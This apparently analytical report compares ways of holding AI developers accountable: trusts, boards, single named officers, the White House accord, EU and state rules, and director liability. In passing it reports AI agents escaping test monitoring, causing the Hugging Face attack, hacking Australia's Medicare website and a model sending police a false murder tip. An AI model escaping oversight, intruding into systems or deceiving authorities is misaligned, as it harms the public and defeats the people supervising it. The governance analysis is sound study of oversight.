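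A trustee can go to court more easily. The Uniform Trust Code requires each trustee to take reasonable care to prevent a co-trustee from committing a serious breach of trust. Delaware has not adopted the code as a whole, but courts have long let one trustee sue to stop another's breach. A lawsuit helps a dissenting trustee if the others are breaking the trust's terms, but hardly at all if they have made an honest judgement that the dissenter thinks is wrong.

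In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue on the company's behalf. Stockholders can bring such a suit, so a dissenting director who owns shares may be able to sue when one without shares cannot. The usual rule that overseers should have no financial interest in the company can therefore prevent them from suing on its behalf.

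Foundation directors at OpenAI can write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under California's memorandum, disputes about the agreement go to a court in San Francisco, so a credible letter from one director could lead to a lawsuit that the director couldn't bring alone. Directors who write take a personal risk, because they have to protect confidential information and whistleblower laws mostly cover employees. A part-time director may have less protection than an engineer who reports the same facts.

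Public resignation is the last resort, and Anthropic's listing has made it more effective. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires a listed company to announce a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule didn't apply to Anthropic when Jay Kreps left its board in May, and loops could only presume that he had a conflict of interest. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's trustees, or OpenAI's directors while OpenAI remains private.

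### Medicines: the Qualified Person

Other industries go further and require one named person to sign before a product can be sold. In the European Union, a company that makes medicines must always have at least one Qualified Person available. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, this person normally has a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry and at least two years' experience in medicine manufacturing.

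Article 51 of the directive makes the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The person must certify in a register that "each production batch satisfies the provisions of this Article". The company must keep the register for at least five years, and inspectors can read it. The EU's manufacturing guidelines don't allow a company to sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it, so one person decides whether to approve each batch.

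The company pays the Qualified Person, and the directive doesn't forbid the company from dismissing them. Qualified Persons are protected mainly because they are hard to replace. If a company dismisses its only Qualified Person for refusing to sign, it can't sell anything until it finds another, and the replacement would risk their career by signing for the same batch. The directive also obliges the company to provide what the person needs for the job. Penalties for Qualified Persons vary by country. Member states enforce their duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend them as soon as proceedings begin.

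Nobody seems to have measured how many bad batches this rule prevents, because every manufacturer in the EU has to follow it, which leaves no comparison group. Certification can miss contamination. In 2018 regulators recalled many versions of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from a Chinese factory. The European Medicines Agency traced the impurity to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. Qualified Persons had certified batches for years because the standard tests did not cover that substance.

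An AI developer would have a worse version of the same problem. A Qualified Person compares each batch with a specification that regulators have already approved, but a new AI model is more like a new drug than a new batch. The signature would suit a narrower task, such as certifying that the model about to go on sale is the one the company tested and that the safeguards in the safety report are switched on.

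### Banks: senior managers

The United Kingdom introduced personal accountability for senior bankers in March 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on the banking scandals had complained of an "accountability firewall", in which top executives claimed not to know what their subordinates had done and collective decisions left nobody clearly to blame.

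Each senior manager now has a statement of responsibilities, a document for the regulators that sets out which parts of the business that person manages. The firm must send a new one when those responsibilities change significantly. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was responsible for that area, since nobody signs a certificate for each product. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can penalise that manager if they prove that he or she did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach.

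Regulators can impose an unlimited fine on the manager, which the firm is not allowed to pay, and can ban the manager from the industry. Causing a bank to fail through a reckless decision is a separate offence that carries up to seven years in prison, though no conviction is known.

This system can fine managers personally, which protects them from pressure by giving them a selfish reason to resist it. A manager who asks for another month of tests can point out that they would have to pay the fine themselves. Regulators also punish attempts to expose whistleblowers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

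The closest case to an AI release is the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 in 2023. A Responsible Scaling Officer who relied on a team's assurance that the safeguards worked would be in a similar position, except that no regulator could fine them under this regime.

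In the authority's 2020 evaluation, most firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own supervisor. The small number of fines could mean either that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

### Company accounts: chief executives and finance chiefs

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires American chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, each officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures, and must tell the auditors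 and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about certain frauds.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements can face a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison, rising to $5 million and twenty years if the certification is wilful. The act also bans retaliation against employees who report fraud. Many executives protect themselves by making the managers below them sign similar statements, which gives those managers a reason to mention problems early.

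Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He had signed false accounts, and five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him. A jury still acquitted him in 2005. A signature proves that an executive saw the document, but prosecutors also have to prove that the executive knew it was false.

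Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. The study can't separate the effect of requiring executives to certify financial reports from the effects of the act's other reforms or the shock of the scandals. Still, it suggests that if an executive had to certify a model's test results, the company might report them more honestly but choose tests that the model was likely to pass.

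In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin (2011) concluded that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure from their chief executives and were not seeking a quick gain from their own shares. A second signature is therefore a weaker check than it looks if the first signatory controls the second one's career.

### Should one person hold the power?

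A named person who holds a power alone knows before deciding that they will be responsible for the consequences, whereas each of five committee members can assume that another has checked the details. One person can also act outside working hours, when a committee might not have a quorum. Outsiders also know whom to question. OpenAI has never published how each member of its safety committee voted on Astra, but if one person had signed for the release, that person could not have claimed to have been outvoted.

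These advantages depend on the person's independence, and most of the candidates are employees. A US House committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, illustrates the risk. Boeing employed engineers to check its aircraft on the government's behalf, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the aircraft, a test pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Giving a duty to one person can therefore fail in two ways, because that person may be too weak to refuse and everyone else may then blame them.

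A single person is more likely to be wrong than a majority of independent colleagues, and may be lobbied or worn down. This is a serious objection to letting one person release a dangerous model. The objection is weaker if the person can only delay a release, because others can correct a mistaken delay within days.

The power most worth giving to one person is the power to block a release temporarily. An officer could hold back a model for two weeks by giving the independent directors written reasons, unless they voted to lift the block. The directors would then have to take a position and couldn't later claim that they hadn't been consulted. Anthropic could adopt this without creating a new office. It would need to state in its policy that a release requires both signatures, send disagreements to the board, and allow only the trust-elected directors to appoint or dismiss the Responsible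 Scaling Officer.

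## What governments ask of boards

Until 2026, the leading American developers mostly designed their own oversight, although two state attorneys general had negotiated OpenAI's. The White House has now asked six companies to each have a committee of independent directors that oversees safety. Rules in Europe, California and New York also affect boards, and they carry fines.

### The White House accord

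On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document with two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives, who signed for their companies, were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch at the White House, but his company did not sign.

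The accord contains four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company should:

1. "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its developer intends. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
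2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to supervise the people running the controls. They and both sets of auditors, inside and outside the company, would report to it. The committee should also make sure that the company fixes the problems they find, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains.

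Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him telling reporters that it was "almost like a constitution, in a way". The executives gave their word but took on no new legal duty. Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not name any.

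A company that ignored the accord could still damage its relations with the administration, which might matter more than a small fine. But Austin (2026) recalls in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few weeks earlier Trump had threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Given that threat, a company has little reason to fear punishment for doing too little about safety.

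The executives who signed the accord promised board committees, but only a board can create them. Zuckerberg and Musk chair their boards and hold enough votes to get the committees they want. Brockman is OpenAI's president but does not appear among its directors, so he could promise only that management would ask for a committee.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. Stan sets out the five commitments that the White House published that evening.

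| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet and review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

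The promise about the board is the weakest of the five. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies "committed" to minimum standards but said only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. Their representatives may have chosen the softer wording because they could not make commitments on behalf of their boards. The aim is also narrower than the accord, under which the committee would receive reports continuously.

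The dates create two further problems. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor has a month before the committee's deadline, which is hardly enough to learn how the company trains and tests its models. The committee will therefore probably review compliance without an audit. It may even meet before the minimum standards exist, since the meeting and the standards have the same deadline.

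The auditor is also likely to start work before the committee first meets, so managers may choose the person who will check them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prevents this for listed companies' financial accounts by requiring the board's audit committee to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The six companies could copy that rule by letting their new committees confirm or replace the safety auditor in January.

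### What the accord leaves out

The published terms don't require a company to show its audits to the public or to any government agency, and they set no time limit for an audit. A company that misses a deadline faces no sanction. The committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but the terms don't state that it can make managers fix them. If an auditor reports that a model's safeguards don't work, the committee can halt the model's release only if the board has given it that authority, which OpenAI's SSC already has.

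The accord also doesn't define "independent", which could mean several things. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, a director is not independent if the company employs them or has employed them in the past three years, or if it pays them more than a modest amount for other work. A director who runs one of the company's customers can still qualify if payments between the two firms are small enough relative to their revenue. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who made up Anthropic's safety and risk committee in October, would probably meet such a test, so Anthropic may need to do little more than put the accord on their agenda.

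OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the board of the company that trains the models. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are its only independent members if independence means having no seat on the company's board.

A director at SpaceX or Meta can pass every employment test of independence and still owe the seat to Musk or Zuckerberg. Stock exchange rules do not treat that as a loss of independence. But this tie may matter most on a committee meant to tell the controlling shareholder that a model is unsafe, so a useful definition of independence would cover it.

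Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already do part of what they promised, so some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. The accord could add most at companies whose boards have no safety committee.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for models capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A company that signs the chapter agrees to assign responsibility for that risk at each level, from the board down to the teams that build the models. It must also give the people responsible the staff, money, information and computing power they need.

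Companies can divide the responsibilities in their own way, but the code describes one arrangement that counts as good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risk that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not be responsible for research or products.
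- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the system works and reports to the overseers.

The code therefore covers boards, committees and individual executives, but the company chooses the people. The third rule is the most demanding. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, he could not be the monitoring executive in this arrangement, because that person has to monitor research. Anthropic could give the task to someone else or justify a different arrangement.

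Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Following the code is the simplest way to show that they do. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

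Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model. Officials there can see who is supposed to be responsible and ask whether that person did the job, which nobody in Washington can do under the accord.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not require a board committee or a responsible executive, so a company could meet this part of the law by describing a system in which the chief executive decides everything.

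SB 53's whistleblower protections require a large developer to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

This rule gives part-time directors a source of bad news other than managers. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If one of them had sent the warning through the anonymous channel, the directors should have received it within three months. A warning emailed to a manager has no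 such route to the board.

The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about whether a company follows its framework. Because a company must keep the promises in its framework, it has a reason to make fewer. That may help explain why OpenAI left the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging safeguards out of its Frontier Governance Framework.

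New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and its wording on governance now largely follows that law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in its financial regulator to receive the reports. A board will want to know about an incident before a regulator does, so the shorter deadline may speed up internal reporting more than any wording about governance.

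| | Board or committee | Individual | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent board committee | None | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| EU code of practice | A board committee or other independent body, in the model arrangement | Executives with separate duties to manage and to monitor risk | In effect for signatories; fines possible under the AI Act |
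| SB 53 | No committee, but directors receive employees' reports each quarter | None | In force |
| RAISE Act | No committee | None in the amended version | In force from 1 January 2027 |

### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to set safety standards for the industry, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and intend to do so without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies would fund the body, which would coordinate pre-release model testing and incident reporting. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it on their own.

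It is unclear who would appoint SAFA's board, how its members would vote or whether a bad test result could delay a release. The companies have named the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, as a model. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and elect some of its governors. The board appoints the governors from outside the industry, who must outnumber those from inside it. If SAFA copied this, the first appointments would matter a great deal, as they did for Anthropic's trust, because the first members would help choose their successors.

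The strongest criticism of the plan is Austin's objection that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), backs it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave SAFA if it disliked a ruling.

If the companies filled SAFA's board with their own people, rivals would also judge one another. They might be too harsh about a competitor's failed safety test, since a delay would help their own sales, and too lenient about incidents, because each expects to have one. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce both risks, provided that the companies did not pick all the outsiders. Görgen doubts that these companies should write the reporting rules at all. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents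 had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September.

SAFA could still supply what the accord lacks, a definition of an independent committee and of what an auditor must test. The committees of all the signatories could then apply the same standard. But Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord and are not among SAFA's three founders, and how the two arrangements will fit together is unsettled.

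### Has self-regulation become official policy?

Görgen argues that the accord turned self-regulation from a bet by the companies into "state policy". Because the president signed it, a developer can answer calls for stricter rules by pointing out that it already does what the government asked. However, no public authority receives the developer's reports or can punish it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

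Austin adds that the accord looks like "a soft antitrust waiver". Competitors that agree on how fast to release products risk breaking competition law, and the accord approves regular meetings between them to set safety standards. A president's signature doesn't change the antitrust statutes, so the approval protects them only while the administration likes the results. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the signatories. A board that wanted to coordinate a delay with rivals would need legal advice before relying on the accord.

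Defenders can reply that the accord leaves room for something stronger. Its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg called it "a start". The administration has also done more than the word "voluntary" suggests. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that doing so was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Officials could then check whether companies met the December dates.

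Whether the accord did harm depends on what would have happened without it. Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed new regulation, so the accord probably did not displace a federal law that was about to pass. But it could make a later law less likely, because legislators may see working committees and auditors as proof that they needn't act. Görgen is right about the terms as written, but it is too early to know whether the accord will replace regulation or become the basis for it.

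### What a dated promise is worth

The best argument for the accord is that its deadline leaves a record of whether each company's independent committee met by 1 February, as promised. Investors and courts can do more with that record than with a general commitment to safety.

At a Delaware company, investors could obtain the record through Section 220, which also gives directors their right to see the company's books. Stockholders have a narrower right, and they need a proper purpose and, to investigate wrongdoing, some credible evidence of it. Since a change to the law in 2025, they can mostly obtain only formal documents, such as the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for those meetings, and the questionnaires in which directors disclose their outside ties. Stockholders could therefore get the minutes of a safety committee's meeting about an audit, and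 the questionnaires would help them check whether the committee was independent. If managers discuss the audit only by email, stockholders will probably never see that discussion.

Securities law could make the promise riskier to fake. Suppose a listed company tells investors that an independent committee has reviewed its compliance, when the committee met for ten minutes and saw no test results. If a safety failure then causes the share price to fall, investors could sue over the misleading statement. They would have to show that the statement mattered to investors and, in most such cases, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. The committee's minutes would be important evidence for either side, and could also matter in a suit against the directors.

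This argument has limits. A company that only promised to "aim" for a meeting has not clearly broken its word if no meeting takes place. A company could also dispute the exact terms, because it was the White House that published the dates. Lawyers who expect lawsuits may advise committees to keep short minutes and hear the auditor's worst findings by telephone. The record will be most useful if the companies confirm the commitments in their own names, for example in their SEC filings.

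SB 53 offers a stronger method. A developer could write the committee, its meeting dates and its right to see the full audit into the framework it publishes in California. Failing to hold the meetings would then break state law, whether or not anyone could prove that investors had been misled. No rule requires this, and a company that leaves the committee out avoids the risk of a fine. A company's willingness to include it would be a good test of how seriously it takes the promise made at the White House.

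## Who answers for a collective decision

A committee can meet on the promised date, read the auditor's report and still approve a dangerous model for release. If the model causes harm, the company may have to pay for it, but the members who voted for the release probably won't, because the law protects them in several ways and lets very few people sue them.

### When a director is liable

Courts assess each director's liability separately, even when the board made the decision together. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a case about a buyout at an unfairly low price, Delaware's Court of Chancery held one outside director liable partly because he was an investment adviser in telecommunications and had reason to know the price was too low. It cleared others who lacked that expertise. By the same reasoning, if Paul Christiano and a colleague without technical training both allowed the release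 of a model with alarming test results, Christiano could be more likely to be held liable.

Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was good for the company. Unless a plaintiff overturns that presumption, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. Suppose Anthropic's directors read the full test results, question the staff who ran the tests and vote 4–3 to release a model, which criminals then use to shut down a hospital network. The four who voted for release are not liable, even if a better board would have refused.

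Judges have two good reasons for this restraint. They see the decision with hindsight, and directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would refuse risks worth taking. But the second reason rests on the assumption that losses fall mainly on shareholders, who can protect themselves by spreading their money across many companies, as the hospital's patients cannot.

A plaintiff can overturn the presumption by showing that directors had a personal stake in the outcome. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company's restructuring, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo personally held equity. D'Angelo was a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 and may still be. To challenge a release decision because of his stake, a plaintiff would have to show that it was large enough, and depended enough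 on the release, to affect his judgement.

Gross negligence also defeats the presumption. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the contract. The decision alarmed boards, and the following year Delaware's legislature let companies adopt a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies now have one. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit.

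Under such a clause, a director who skims a safety report and misses the worst result pays nothing, but one who votes for the release knowing that the report is false may have to pay.

### The duty to monitor

Directors can also be liable for something they never voted on. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court later classed a failure to do so as a breach of loyalty, so the charter clause that excuses carelessness doesn't cover it. A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no real effort to create such a system or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

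In the two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), plaintiffs almost always lost these cases. The stockholders in *Marchand* sued after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. They alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and that managers had not told the board about alarming test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. The case settled for $60 million.

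In its 2021 *Boeing* ruling, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The stockholders alleged that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court refused to dismiss the claim, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

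Dangerous capabilities are as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker, so a developer's board that never discussed them would be vulnerable to a lawsuit. But a board can meet much of its duty to oversee this risk by creating a committee and putting safety on its agenda. Directors who set up the committee that the White House accord asks for will therefore be harder to sue, whether or not the committee makes any model safer.

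The nearest precedent to the Hugging Face attack favours directors. In 2020 hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter the systems of thousands of its customers. Stockholders sued, complaining that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed their case in 2022. It criticised the board, but two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and the stockholders had not shown that directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law.

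California's SB 53 could make that defence harder for AI companies. A breach of a company's published safety framework violates the law, so a director who knowingly tolerates one is tolerating illegal conduct. A director who has received an employee's anonymous warning in a quarterly report can no longer claim not to have known about the problem.

Even directors who lose a lawsuit seldom pay with their own money. Boeing's insurers covered the whole settlement. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 American cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid from their own pockets. The threat of a lawsuit still uses up directors' time and harms their reputations, which may be why boards take the duty to monitor seriously.

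### What a dissent protects

A director who votes against a release is not liable for it just because the others outvoted them, but they may need to prove how they voted. In many American states, the law presumes that a director who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or the director promptly sends one in writing. Delaware has a rule of this kind for unlawful dividends and share purchases. For other decisions there, a recorded dissent is simply good evidence.

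Dissent gives much less protection against a claim that the board failed to monitor, because such a claim often concerns a subject that never came to a vote. A director who worries that test results aren't reaching the board should ask for them in writing and keep asking. One objection in the minutes, followed by two years of silence, could help a plaintiff, because the objection proves that the director knew about the problem.

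The Uniform Trust Code protects a dissenting trustee who tells a co-trustee about the disagreement and then carries out the majority's decision, unless that decision is a serious breach of trust. Delaware has not adopted the code, so an Anthropic trustee would have to check the trust agreement and Delaware's own rules before relying on this protection.

### Who can sue

Stockholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. They must normally have owned shares when the wrong occurred, and must first either ask the board to sue or show that the directors couldn't consider that request impartially. Any damages go to the company. The hospital in the earlier example could sue Anthropic for its own losses, but it couldn't sue the directors for breaching duties they owe to Anthropic.

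Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against other people's interests, but those people cannot enforce that duty. Under Delaware law, only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can enforce it. In a listed company, holding shares worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore made this duty much easier to enforce. In a private company worth a trillion dollars, a plaintiff would need $20 billion of stock to sue. Now a small pension fund or a group of wealthy individuals who care more about safety than returns could bring the case.

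Plaintiffs would still find it hard to win. The statute treats a decision about the balance as proper if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the clause for carelessness blocks damages too. Plaintiffs could realistically hope only for a court order. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the company's filing as giving it "wiggle room" on that promise, and the law gives the company more room than the filing does. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that PBC status "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

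A charity has no stockholders, so the state enforces its purpose. In *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the San Francisco Foundation says that supervising charitable funds is primarily the attorney general's responsibility. Members of the public can do little more than ask the attorney general to act. A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups did so in May 2026, urging California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

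Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries, and because it is not a charity, no attorney general has an obvious duty to supervise it. That leaves enforcement to the company and the long-term stockholders the trust's drafters mentioned in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, so the trustees answer mainly to people with money in the company. A stockholder is more likely to complain when the trustees elect directors who delay profitable models than when they elect directors who don't.

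Suppose, then, that a director of Anthropic, one of its trustees and a member of OpenAI's SSC each wrongly let a release go ahead.

| | Anthropic director | Anthropic trustee | Member of OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely mistake | Voting against a proposal to hold the model back | Approving a Risk Report that relies on comparison with rivals, or keeping directors who neglect safety | Approving the release or failing to halt it |
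| Duty | To balance profit, the public purpose and the people affected | To serve the trust's purpose | To serve the Foundation's mission |
| Who can sue | Stockholders, with a minimum holding for the balancing duty | The company and qualifying stockholders | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Main protection | Business judgment rule and, almost certainly, a charter clause | Whatever the unpublished trust agreement provides | Business judgment rule and probably a similar clause |

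The director is the easiest of these people to sue, but would not be liable for a careful decision that turned out badly. The director's legal position is weakest if the board ignored warnings.

Trustees face the least legal risk. Delaware law lets a trust agreement excuse them from liability for almost anything except wilful misconduct. They can also point out that the directors, not the trust, decided to release the model. The exception is a Risk Report that needs the trust's explicit approval, because the trustees' votes are part of that decision.

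A committee member's liability may depend more on motive than on the mistake itself, because the SSC is allowed to consider only the mission. A member who misjudged the safeguards would be protected, but one who knowingly allowed the release of a dangerous model to avoid a fall in OpenAI's valuation might not be, since a court could treat that as bad faith. The attorney general would need evidence of the member's reasons, which members rarely write down.

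### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the public. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

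California alleges that the attack was foreseeable. The state claims that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while training and testing its models, and ran those tests in an environment it knew to be flawed. In the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. California also accuses the company of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about its monitoring.

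The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also complains that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Whether the SSC knew about most of the 80 incidents is not public. If it did, its members will have to explain why the testing continued, and if it didn't, the reporting system failed.

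OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack. His argument may help OpenAI on fairness, but it hurts the company on foreseeability, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every laboratory has. It is also no defense against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards.

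California named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and no director, executive or committee member. It also sued "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets a plaintiff add people whose identity or role it doesn't yet know. Directors could in theory be among them, because California courts have held individuals liable under the unfair competition law when they personally took part in the unlawful practice. But plaintiffs in the state use the placeholder routinely, so it is weak evidence that Bonta plans to pursue anyone on the SSC.

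California is suing over OpenAI's business practices and the danger to the public. It has not based the case on the Foundation directors' duties to their charity, though Attorney General Bonta's office supervises charities. After the restructuring, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed the proper use of charitable assets and the priority of safety among the things it had secured. In a suit to enforce the directors' duties, the state could have asked them what they knew and when. It may get the same evidence in this suit if the case reaches discovery.

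The complaint names both the Foundation and the company and refers to them together as "OpenAI", so it treats the body that was supposed to check the tests and the business that ran them as a single wrongdoer. If the Foundation has to pay penalties, the money will come from assets meant for charity, not from the directors who may have failed to supervise.

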